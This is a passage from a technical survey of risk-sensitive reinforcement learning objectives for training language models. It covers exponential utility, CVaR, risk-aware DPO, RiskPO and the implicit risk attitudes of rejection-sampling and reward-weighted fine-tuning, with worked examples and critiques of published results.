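Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning dealt with rare disasters long before anyone trained language models with rewards. It mostly concerns random environments, where a gust of wind or a market crash can make a sensible decision turn out badly. Its main tools are exponential utility, variance penalties and CVaR, the mean reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The formulas are fairly easy to apply to text generation, but some of the problems they were meant to solve don't arise there.

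### Exponential utility over many steps

The field's basic model is the Markov decision process. In a state $s$, an agent picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a random next state $s'$. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) gave the agent constant risk sensitivity and looked for the policy whose total reward has the highest certainty equivalent.

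Exponential utility makes this tractable because the exponential of a sum is a product. Rewards that the agent has already earned become a common factor, so they don't affect what it should do next. Let $V(s)$ be the expected value of $e^{\beta\times\text{(rewards still to come)}}$ under the best choices. For positive $\beta$ and no discounting,

$$V(s)=\max_a\; e^{\beta r(s,a)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

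For negative $\beta$, a minimum replaces the maximum. This is the multiplicative Bellman equation, and the agent can solve it backwards from the last step. Substituting $W=\frac1\beta\log V$ gives a version that holds for both signs:

$$W(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\tfrac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta W(s')}\mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

In the logarithmic version, the value of a state is the next reward plus the entropic certainty equivalent of everything after it. Noorani and colleagues prefer the multiplicative version for learning from samples, because the logarithmic one takes the logarithm of an expectation, which standard sampled updates can't estimate properly.

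If a reward $t$ steps ahead is discounted by a factor of $d^t$, with $d<1$, the agent's effective risk parameter for that reward shrinks to $\beta d^t$. The best action in a state can then depend on how much time has passed, so the optimal policy for exponential utility is not necessarily stationary, as Jaquette (1976) showed in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*.

### Why a variance penalty can punish success

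A simpler idea is to maximize the mean reward minus $\lambda$ times the variance. With $m$ for the mean and $\sigma^2$ for the variance, differentiating this objective gives each sample the advantage

$$(r-m)-\lambda\big((r-m)^2-\sigma^2\big).$$

The squared term penalizes rewards above the mean as much as rewards equally far below it. Suppose 90% of a policy's outputs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 11, for a mean of 2 and a variance of 9. At $\lambda=1/4$, this policy scores −0.25 on the objective, below a policy that always earns 1, even though it never earns less than 1. The outputs that earn 11 get an advantage of −9 and those that earn 1 get +1, so training would suppress the best outputs.

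Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, recommend CVaR partly because it avoids some of the shortcomings of variance-based measures.

### CVaR and its gradient

CVaR looks awkward to optimize, since the boundary of the worst $\alpha$ moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way around this in 2000. For rewards, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_c\Big\{c-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,(c-r)^+\Big\},$$

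where $(z)^+$ means $\max(z,0)$. The best $c$ is the $\alpha$-quantile $q$, the reward at the boundary of the worst $\alpha$.

For a fixed $c$, this is an expected utility with the same shape as the ceiling $\min(r,c)$ from the section on concave transforms. In CVaR, the ceiling is a quantile of the policy's own rewards, so it rises as the policy improves. CVaR therefore doesn't permanently limit how much the policy can gain by exploiting the reward model.

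At the best $c$, moving $c$ slightly has no first-order effect, so the gradient only has to account for the change in the policy:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r-q,\,0)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) expressed the gradient of the CVaR as a conditional expectation that a trainer can estimate from samples. They used this gradient estimate to train a Tetris controller.

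Take ten sampled rewards and $\alpha=0.3$. The worst three are −8, −3 and −1, so the CVaR is −4, while the mean of all ten is 1. The empirical quantile is −1, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression at $c=-1$ gives $-1-(7+2)/(10\times0.3)=-4$, as it should. At $c=-3$ it gives −4.67 and at $c=2$ it gives −4.33, both lower. The advantages are:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
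| Reward | −8 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary advantage | −9 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR advantage | −23.3 | −6.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR advantage, centred | −20.3 | −3.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only two of the ten samples provide information about what to avoid. After centring, the other eight all get the same advantage, so training reinforces an output with a reward of 5 no more strongly than one with a reward of −1.

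Subtracting the quantile is essential. If the trainer discards the best seven samples and runs an ordinary update on the other three, the baseline will probably be close to the mean reward of those three, which is −4. The advantages are then −4, 1 and 3, so training encourages the output that earned −3, even though it was the second worst of the ten.

### Wasted samples and ignored successes

At $\alpha=0.05$, a batch of 64 samples contains only about three from the tail, so training on the tail alone is inefficient. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem and a second one, called "blindness to success". If the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes all fail in the same way, their rewards don't show the agent what would work better, and the episodes that did work are outside the tail.

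With 0/1 rewards the blindness can be total. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\Big).$$

At $\alpha=0.2$ this is zero for every success rate up to 80%. A policy that improves from 10% to 70% gains nothing, and the gradient is zero throughout.

Greenberg and colleagues start with $\alpha=1$, which is ordinary training, and gradually lower it to the target. They call this schedule heuristic but found it sufficient. To get more tail samples, they use the cross-entropy method, which learns to generate difficult conditions more often. They then correct for the oversampling with importance weights in the gradient estimate. A language-model trainer could similarly oversample prompts that tend to produce bad outputs. Oversampling bad outputs to the same prompt is harder, because the importance weight of a long text is a product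 of many token probability ratios and can vary enormously.

Other methods keep some weight on every sample. Chow and Ghavamzadeh optimize a combination of the mean and CVaR. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) weights whole episodes by rank and finds that moderately pessimistic weights work best. In simulated robot tasks, these weights reduced unsafe behaviour and raised the total reward.

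### Plans that change midway

CVaR has another problem in tasks with several steps. Suppose an agent's first step earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent can then take a sure 1 or flip a coin for 0 or 3. Before the first step, CVaR with $\alpha=1/2$ is the mean over the worst half of outcomes, which are those where the first step earns 0. That mean is 1.5 with the coin flip and 1 with the sure reward, so the best plan is to flip the coin if the first step earns 0.

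After the bad start, the worst half of the coin flip is worth 0, which is less than the sure 1, so an agent using the same measure with the same $\alpha$ now makes the safe choice. This is time inconsistency. Exponential utility avoids it when there is no discounting, because the first reward factors out. At $\beta=-1$, the coin flip has a certainty equivalent of 0.64 both before and after the first step, so the agent always takes the sure 1.

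One remedy is to keep the original objective and let the agent's choices depend on how much reward it has earned so far. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) proved in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that this works for a broad family of certainty equivalents. The problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with an extended state. The other remedy is a nested risk measure, which applies the risk measure again at each step to the value of the remaining steps. The resulting plans are consistent, but the caution accumulates from step to step. For the sum of ten independent coin flips worth 0 or 1, the mean of the worst half of totals is 3.77. A nested CVaR with $\alpha=1/2$ counts only the worst half of outcomes at every flip, so it values the same sum at 0, a total that has a probability of one in 1,024.

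### What carries over to text

Markowitz and colleagues list three sources of randomness: the starting state, the environment's transitions and the policy's own sampling. In text generation, the starting state is the prompt. The transitions are deterministic, because choosing a token appends it to the text. The risk therefore comes from variation in the prompts and the model's sampling.

Much of the classical motivation for risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is that it helps controllers cope when the physics of their task changes. Noorani and colleagues, for example, trained controllers to balance a pole of one length and tested them on shorter and longer poles. Both risk-averse and risk-seeking training handled the change better than ordinary training did. This motivation does not apply to generating a single answer, which has no comparable physics that could change.

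Time inconsistency also matters less, because training usually gives a single reward at the end, so there are no earlier rewards to remember, and the model conditions on the whole text so far anyway. The older theory applies more directly to agents that use tools or talk to people over many turns, because their environments respond unpredictably and they may collect rewards along the way.

Under a KL penalty, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and the earlier closed form together give CVaR's optimum:

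$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c-r(y))^+}{\alpha\gamma}\right),$$

where $c$ is the $\alpha$-quantile under $\pi^*$ itself. Outputs above the quantile keep their base-policy proportions to one another. For the earlier outputs A, B and C, with rewards −2, 1 and 3, setting $\alpha=1/2$ and $\gamma=1$ gives $c=1$ and probabilities of 0.002, 0.798 and 0.200. A almost disappears, while B remains four times as likely as C, just as in the base policy. Training on the raw reward to the same KL of 0.68 leaves A at about 7%, but raises C to 48%. CVaR spends the whole KL budget on avoiding A.

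CVaR has a practical advantage over exponential utility with a negative $\beta$ because $\alpha$ is a fraction of outcomes, so its meaning doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. But exponential utility uses every sample and still distinguishes good outputs from mediocre ones.

When a batch pools samples from different prompts, the "worst" samples may come from prompts whose Bradley–Terry offsets happen to be low, so the trainer should first centre the rewards within each prompt. But centring also removes real differences in difficulty between prompts, which eliminates the aversion to hard prompts that pooling was supposed to provide.

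### CVaR against toxic text

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues applied CVaR to language-model training in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). They trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). One task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and two others were to continue comments and web text without toxicity. A classifier supplied the rewards.

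The method first fine-tunes the model on positive or non-toxic text. Reinforcement learning then starts with full batches and gradually restricts each update to the fraction $\alpha$ of samples with the lowest returns. Each sample comes from its own randomly drawn prompt, so returns vary with both the prompt and the model's sampling. A response to a hostile prompt is therefore likely to be among the lowest-return samples however well the model handles the prompt.

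The evaluation also concentrates on prompts. The table shows the average score of continuations for the worst test prompts, where higher is better:

| Task | Model | Ordinary training | CVaR method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, sentiment | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, non-toxicity | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

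The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs. The runs on film reviews varied so much that the gap is only about twice its standard error, but the improvement on Jigsaw is much clearer. GPT-J was trained only once, and a time limit stopped that run after 70% of the training data.

These results show better handling of hostile prompts, but not whether the worst of many answers to the same prompt improved, which a developer worried about rare bad samples would want to know.

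It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from risk aversion. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 on film reviews raised the average reward on 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76. At equal KL, a more risk-averse objective should not raise the average. Perhaps the CVaR runs moved further from the base policy. Chaudhary and colleagues adjust the KL coefficient using only the selected samples, which leaves the KL over all prompts uncontrolled. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts human text, rose from 46.3 to 48.6 when they lowered $\alpha$, which fits this explanation.

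The update also differs from the CVaR gradient because it runs PPO on the selected samples and trains the critic on them too, so the baseline isn't the quantile. If prompts explain most of the variation in reward, this amounts to ordinary training on the hardest prompts, which is reasonable. But the update can encourage bad outputs when most of the variation comes from randomness in sampling, as in the example with ten rewards.

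One sample continuation also shows that the reward did not account for consistency with the prompt. The prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, and the CVaR-trained model wrote that the acting "was fantastic and I loved."

### Risk-aware DPO and the risk of drift

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model or any sampling from the policy during training. It treats

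$$\gamma\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward of an output, up to a constant for each prompt, and raises this quantity for the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a term that measures how far the model has drifted from the base policy along each output:

$$D(x,y)=\sum_t \Phi_{z\sim\pi_0}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_0(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

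Here $z$ is a possible next token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $\Phi$ is CVaR or an entropic risk measure. If $\Phi$ were the plain average, $D$ would be a sum of KL divergences, as in the earlier method TDPO. The risk measure gives more weight to one tail of the log-ratios.

So the lottery is over the next token the base policy might write, and the payoff is a change in log-probability. A token can score low on this measure without making the answer worse, and a harmful answer can score high if the base policy would have written it too. Although the derivation starts from risk-sensitive values of reward, the final loss contains no estimate of how bad the worst answers are.

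In the first version of the loss, the new term discourages drift along the rejected output and encourages it along the preferred one. A second version blocks the gradient for the preferred output, so the term only discourages drift along the rejected one.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with GPT-2 Large on film reviews and with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's preference data. They measured drift and "reward accuracy", which is how often the trained model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred output than for the rejected one. On the preference data, the second version almost always had higher accuracy and less drift than the alternatives.

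The method's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 55.7%, against 52.2% for the corresponding version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. These figures are hard to believe, since the opponent was a GPT-4 model, and small Pythia models shouldn't beat it more than half the time. The judge appears to have been a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. At most, the scores can be used to rank the training methods. The drift results are more convincing and support using the method to stay close to a trusted base policy.

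### RiskPO's bundles of questions

For mathematics, where rewards are 0 or 1, CVaR on single answers has the flat region described above. *RiskPO* avoids it by grouping five randomly drawn questions into a bundle, with one answer to each. The bundle's score is its number of correct answers. The objective gives 1.5 times the normal weight to the worst 20% of bundle scores, normal weight to the next 60%, and none to the best 20%. *RiskPO* uses running estimates of the 20% and 80% quantiles during training. If these are 1 and 4, a bundle with four or five correct answers gets an advantage of 0, one with two correct gets −2, and one with none gets −4.5. All five answers in a bundle share its advantage, so a correct answer can get a negative advantage because others in the bundle are wrong.

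The lottery is the total score on five random questions. Because each question is drawn at random, each answer is correct with a probability equal to the policy's average success rate. The number of correct answers therefore follows a binomial distribution that depends only on that average, not on whether failures are concentrated on hard questions. For example, a policy with a 50% chance of solving each question has the same distribution of total scores as one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest.

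Therefore, no risk measure on these scores can favour success that is spread evenly across questions. The other answers in an answer's bundle are also unrelated to the difficulty of its question, so a correct answer has the same average gain over a wrong one on every question. Apart from clipping and drift in the quantile estimates, RiskPO's expected update points in the same direction as ordinary training with equal prompt weights.

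The reported gains may therefore have other causes. Unlike standard GRPO, RiskPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and it computes its clipping ratio for whole answers instead of single tokens. Its advantages are also never positive, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can affect training when clipping and repeated updates are used. *RiskPO* reports almost the same average training reward as GRPO but a better lower tail. For independently drawn bundles, equal averages should mean equal tails, so that difference also needs another explanation.

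The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 17,000 mathematics problems, with ten answers per question and no KL penalty. Averaged over six benchmarks, pass@1 was 46.7% for RiskPO, 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. On the two benchmarks with only 30 problems each, RiskPO solved three more problems in total than DAPO, which accounts for 60% of its lead over DAPO in the six-benchmark average. On the larger MATH test set, in a run that started from a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO scored 56.2%, DAPO 55.2% and GRPO 54.3%.

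The ablations used MATH and GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. The average score was 65.8% with single questions, 68.3% with bundles of five and 66.7% with bundles of ten. GRPO scored 66.6% on the same tests, so without bundling the quantile objective did worse than GRPO. Reversing the objective to favour the best bundles helped for the first 50 steps, but training then stalled at about 54% on MATH, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. *RiskPO* attributes the gap to risk aversion. Since the average direction of the updates is the same in both versions, their size and noise are more likely causes.

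A developer who wants to guard against a model's own bad outputs should instead apply CVaR to several outputs for the same prompt, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* does. With 16 outputs per prompt, $\alpha=0.25$ leaves four in the tail, while a much smaller $\alpha$ leaves one or none.

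## Training on the best samples: the risk attitude inside rejection sampling and reward weighting

CVaR training uses a policy's worst outputs, but a simpler and very common method trains language models on the best ones. The developer samples outputs from the current policy, scores them, discards the poor ones or gives them less weight, and fine-tunes the model on the resulting data with the ordinary text-prediction loss. The cycle can repeat with samples from the new policy. The method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning when the developer discards outputs, and reward-weighted regression when the developer gives them graded weights.

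The recipe doesn't mention a utility function, but the weights act as one. If output $y$ has weight $w(y)\ge 0$, the fit maximizes the weighted log-likelihood $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[w(y)\log\pi(y)]$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy that wrote the samples. A model that could set every probability freely would end up at

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)=\pi_k(y)\,\frac{w(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}w}.$$

At the start of the fit, the gradient is $\mathbb{E}[w\,\nabla\log\pi]$, which is the ordinary policy gradient for an expected utility with $u=w$, so the choice of weights determines the risk attitude.

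### Reward-weighted regression as expectation-maximization

Reward-weighted regression usually sets $w=e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring samples. Nachum and colleagues describe how Peters and Schaal derived the method from expectation-maximization, a technique that maximizes the logarithm of a sum by repeatedly maximizing a simpler lower bound. For any distribution $q$ over outputs, Jensen's inequality gives

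$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,e^{r/\tau}\;\ge\;\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{q(y)}.$$

The first step holds the policy at $\pi_k$ and chooses $q(y)\propto\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$, which turns the bound into an equality. The second step holds $q$ fixed and maximizes the bound over $\pi$. This is the same as maximizing the weighted log-likelihood $\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y)$, the only part of the bound that depends on $\pi$. A complete round therefore never lowers $\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{r/\tau}$. Multiplying this quantity by $\tau$ gives the entropic certainty equivalent with $\beta=1/\tau$, so the method optimizes a risk-seeking objective.

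One exact round multiplies the policy by $e^{r/\tau}$ and renormalizes, so $n$ rounds are equivalent to one round at temperature $\tau/n$. For the earlier outputs A, B and C, with rewards −2, 1 and 3, C starts at a probability of 0.1. At $\tau=1$, it rises to 0.63 after one round, 0.93 after two and 0.99 after three. As $n$ grows, the probability of the highest-scoring output approaches 1.

These policies are also the optima of KL-regularized training on the raw reward. One exact round from the base policy gives the optimum with $\gamma=\tau$, and $n$ rounds give the optimum with $\gamma=\tau/n$. So although the method climbs a risk-seeking objective, it passes through policies that have the highest mean reward for their KL divergence from the base.

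Risk seeking appears when the fit is incomplete. In the three-action example from the section on exponential utility, a small gradient step at $\beta=2$ made the best action less likely, whereas a complete fit at the matching temperature, $\tau=0.5$, raises its probability from 1% to 2.3%. A developer who takes only a few gradient steps per round therefore gets something close to RS-GRPO with $\beta=1/\tau$, and the temperature then affects risk seeking as well as speed.

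The effects of successive rounds compound because each round starts from samples that the previous one already shifted. Nachum and colleagues remove this effect by dividing each weight by the policy's probability of the output, so that the target remains proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$ throughout training. These weights varied too much early in training to be used alone, so Nachum and colleagues added the weighted term to the ordinary expected-reward objective. With the best settings for each method, a small recurrent network learned multi-digit addition in five of five runs, compared with one of five for REINFORCE with an entropy bonus. Dividing by the probability of a long text would make the weights far more variable.

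### A fixed bar or the top of each batch

Rejection sampling replaces the smooth weights with a cutoff. The cutoff can be a fixed score or a fixed fraction of each batch, and the two choices lead to different risk attitudes.

With a fixed threshold $c$, outputs that score at least $c$ get weight 1 and the rest get weight 0. One exact round of training gives the base policy's distribution restricted to passing outputs. Every sample then passes, so a second round changes nothing. This rule is satisficing, or accepting anything good enough. Its objective is the probability of reaching the threshold, so a policy that always scores 1.5 ranks above a coin flip between 0 and 4 when the threshold is 1, but below it when the threshold is 3. The log-sigmoid transform at $\gamma=1$ is a soft version of the same rule.

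When each round keeps the top fraction $\varepsilon$ of its batch, the reward cutoff rises as the policy improves. If the rewards have no ties, the first exact round keeps the top $\varepsilon$ of the base policy's outputs, the second keeps the top $\varepsilon^2$, and so on. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, three rounds leave only the best 0.1%. Nothing stops the process before it reaches the highest score, even if that score is high by mistake.

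The cross-entropy method works this way. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) explains that it began as a way to estimate the probability of rare events, such as a score above some high threshold. To find a maximum, the user samples from a distribution, selects a set number of the highest-scoring ("elite") samples, refits the distribution to them and repeats. Because every elite sample has equal weight, the first gradient step raises the chance of scoring above the current cutoff, which is the same as raising the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile of the rewards.

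### The risk-seeking policy gradient

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, aim for the mean of the top fraction instead of its boundary. Their objective is the mirror image of CVaR:

$$J_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[r\mid r\ge q\big],\qquad \nabla J_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-q)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid r\ge q\big],$$

where $q$ is the $(1-\varepsilon)$-quantile. For the ten sampled rewards used earlier to illustrate CVaR, the best three are 4, 5 and 5. The cross-entropy method would weight them equally. The risk-seeking gradient gives an advantage of 3.3 to each of the two samples that earned 5 and zero to all the others, including the one that earned 4.

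Petersen and colleagues built the method for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a dataset. A recurrent network generates a formula token by token, and the reward rises towards 1 as the formula's error falls. Only the best formula found during the search matters, so a policy that generates mostly poor formulas is acceptable if it occasionally generates a correct one.

The tests used the 12 Nguyen benchmark problems, with 100 runs per problem and 2 million formulas per run. A run counted as a success only if it recovered the exact formula. The risk-seeking gradient succeeded in 83.6% of runs, while the ordinary policy gradient, with the same network and the same constraints on formulas, succeeded in 46.7%. A third version, priority queue training, which trains the network to reproduce a running list of the best formulas found so far, succeeded in 75.2%. Genetic programming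 succeeded in 60.1%, and the commercial program Eureqa in 73.9%.

The risk-seeking gradient had its largest advantage over the ordinary one on $x^6+x^5+x^4+x^3+x^2+x$, where it succeeded 100% of the time and the ordinary gradient 1%. On $\sqrt x$ the rates were 96% and 5%, and Petersen and colleagues also compared the full distributions of rewards for that problem. By the end of training, the ordinary gradient had the higher mean reward over whole batches, but the risk-seeking gradient had the higher mean among the top samples and had found a better formula. The ordinary gradient's top samples stopped improving early.

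This is strong evidence that the objective matters for search when the reward is exact and takes little compute to evaluate, but weaker evidence that it matters for chatbots, whose users see one typical sample.

### Paying for noise

Petersen and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards on one benchmark. The risk-seeking gradient kept recovering the formula at high noise levels, whereas priority queue training depended heavily on luck, probably because a mediocre formula with one lucky score can stay on the list of best formulas indefinitely.

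Sampling afresh in each round doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Cross-Entropy method*, a paper on the method's convergence, poses a choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that yields 2 or −2 with equal probability. The sure option has the higher mean. The procedure starts by choosing each option half the time, draws 100 samples and keeps the best ten. About 25 samples yield 2, so the ten best almost certainly all come from the gamble, and after one round the policy always gambles.

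Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, show that this holds generally. When scores are noisy, keeping a top percentage of samples optimizes a quantile of each solution's scores instead of their expected value. In the example, the 90% quantile is 2 for the gamble and 1 for the sure payoff. Goschin and colleagues offer a variant, Proportional CE, that effectively optimizes the expected value.

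Exponential weights have the same bias to a degree that the temperature controls. In this example they favour the gamble at $\tau=1$ and the sure payoff at $\tau=2$. If the payoffs are real, the developer may want that risk attitude. If the variation comes from inconsistent annotators or an erratic judge, the weights pay for measurement error. Suppose an output's label is its true reward $r$ plus normal noise with variance $s^2$. Averaged over the noise, its weight is

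$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{(r+\text{noise})/\tau}=\exp\!\left(\frac{r+s^2/(2\tau)}{\tau}\right),$$

so training treats it as if its reward were $s^2/(2\tau)$ higher. With $\tau=0.5$ and a standard deviation of 1, the bonus is a full point.

A similar term appears when developers fit the reward model itself with exponential weights, which make it most accurate on the high-reward outputs that the trained policy will favour. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse this in a simplified setting where the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input. Each example's squared error has the weight $e^{\text{label}/\tau}$. An example whose noise happens to be positive thus counts for more than one whose noise is negative, and the best fit is

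$$r^*(y)+m_\tau,\qquad m_\tau=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{noise}\cdot e^{\text{noise}/\tau}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,e^{\text{noise}/\tau}},$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. For noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, $m_\tau$ is 0.31 at $\tau=1$ and 0.90 at $\tau=0.1$, close to the largest possible error.

In their setting every output has the same noise distribution, so the shift is constant and doesn't change the policy. The shift no longer cancels if some outputs have noisier labels than others. With normal noise it is $s^2/\tau$, so an output that annotators disagree on would look better than an equally good one that they agree on.

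Averaging several independent labels before taking the exponential reduces the problem. Four labels cut the variance, and with it the bonus, to a quarter. Another option, which Higuchi and colleagues also analyse, is to compute the weights from an earlier reward model's predictions instead of the raw labels. The label noise then no longer affects the weights, but the error bound gains a factor that can grow quickly as the temperature falls, because the earlier model's mistakes can concentrate the fit on a narrow region. Their results are bounds for Gaussian inputs, not measurements on language models. They still give a reason to start with a high temperature and lower it later, since a low temperature early on can make the model overfit a few misleading high-reward samples.

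Weights proportional to the reward avoid the bonus, because noise with a mean of zero averages out. On a single prompt, one exact round of training with these weights raises the mean reward by the variance divided by the mean. For a policy that earns 1 or 3 with equal probability, the mean rises from 2 to 2.5. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that this method converges to the best policy if the model can represent any policy. It also shows that non-linear transforms of the reward can change which policy is best, contrary to an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal.

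However, the rewards must be positive, and the result depends on their zero point. Adding 100 to both rewards in the example shrinks the first round's gain from 0.5 to 0.01. Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero on every prompt, so this version suits them poorly.

### How many correct answers each prompt contributes

With 0/1 rewards, filtering keeps the correct answers and cannot rank them further. The risk attitude then depends on how many correct answers each prompt contributes to the fine-tuning data.

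Suppose the developer draws the same number of samples for every prompt and pools all the correct ones. The expected gradient at the first step is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\,\nabla p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the success rate. This is the ordinary expected-reward gradient, with equal prompt weights.

Suppose instead that every prompt contributes the same number of correct samples. Each prompt's average is now taken over correct answers only, which divides it by $p(x)$:

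$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\frac{\nabla p(x)}{p(x)}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\nabla\log p(x).$$

This maximizes the average log success rate, the objective that MaxRL uses, and it favours hard prompts.

Pooling treats prompts equally even though easy prompts fill most of the dataset, because each correct answer to an easy prompt has a smaller effect. If we draw ten samples from each of two prompts, with success rates of 10% and 90%, the pool contains on average one correct answer from the first and nine from the second. If one parameter controls the log-odds of success on each prompt, a correct answer pushes it up by $1-p$, which is 0.9 on the hard prompt and 0.1 on the easy one. The total push is the same for both prompts, since $1\times0.9 = 9\times0.1$. If we instead kept one correct answer from each prompt, the push would be nine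 times as large on the hard prompt.

The equality holds only at the first step. As the fit continues on the same data, the model learns to reproduce the samples, and if it lacks the capacity to fit them all, easy prompts influence the result more because they supply more of the samples. Štrupl and colleagues note the same effect in their setting, where an imperfect fit gives more weight to errors in states with higher value. Pooling still has a sensible long-run objective, because a complete round is an expectation-maximization step on the logarithm of the average success rate. A complete round can't lower that average, but it may lower the success rate on a hard prompt while raising it on several easy ones.

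In practice developers can't collect equal numbers, because some prompts yield no correct answer at all. If they draw $N$ samples and keep one correct answer wherever there is one, the prompt weight becomes

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}.$$

With $N=16$, this is 1.1 at a success rate of 90%, 2.0 at 50% and 14.9 at 1%, and it can't exceed 16. So a rule that looks like deduplication shifts training strongly towards hard prompts, up to a limit set by the number of samples.

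### Advantage-weighted regression, STaR, RAFT and ReST

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) changes the risk attitude of reward-weighted regression by subtracting a learned estimate $V$ of the average reward in each state, so the weight becomes $e^{(r-V)/\tau}$. For text, the state is the prompt, and the subtraction cancels the arbitrary offset in that prompt's rewards. Prompts with more variable rewards still have larger average weights. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the average weight is 1.6, and at twice that standard deviation it is 7.4. Dividing by the average weight within each prompt, as Nachum and colleagues do in their version of reward-weighted regression, removes this difference.

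Peng and colleagues also cap the weights to stop rare, huge values from destabilizing training, so samples whose weights would exceed the cap all count equally. They also reuse samples from earlier policies, which slows the compounding. In the example with A, B and C, the second round raises C to 0.93 with fresh samples, but only to 0.88 if half the samples come from the base policy. If all came from the base policy, C would stay at 0.63 however often the developer repeated the fit.

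In simulated control tasks, Peng and colleagues report large improvements over reward-weighted regression and results competitive with established algorithms. They call the baseline crucial. Those tasks involve many steps and continuous movements, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to single answers.

The best-known filtering methods for language models differ mainly in their selection rules. STaR, from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then fine-tunes it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. With one attempt per problem, this selection rule is pooling, so it is risk neutral at the first step. But STaR also gives the model the correct answer to each problem it failed and asks for the reasoning again, which puts hard problems back into the data.

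RAFT (2023) usually samples several responses per prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Because it selects by rank, it is risk seeking over outputs, and a single round trains the model to imitate best-of-N sampling. With 0/1 rewards, the developer also has to drop prompts where every response failed, or the model will train on wrong answers. With those prompts dropped, RAFT becomes the one-correct-answer-per-prompt rule above.

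ReST, also from 2023, generates a large batch of outputs and fine-tunes on it several times, each time with a higher reward threshold. Each pass satisfices, but the rising threshold makes the sequence increasingly risk seeking until the next batch. A later variant for 0/1 rewards caps the number of correct solutions it keeps per problem, which limits the influence of easy problems.

The most relevant recent evidence on these rules is Sun and colleagues' comparison of MaxRL and GRPO, described earlier, which favoured weighting prompts by $1/p$. That test used online policy-gradient training and included failures, so it supports balancing the prompts more than it supports fine-tuning on successes alone. A developer comparing two filtering methods should therefore hold the number of examples per prompt fixed. Otherwise, the effect of changing the prompt weights could be mistaken for the effect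 of choosing better answers.

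## Fitting the transform to best-of-N or worst-of-N use

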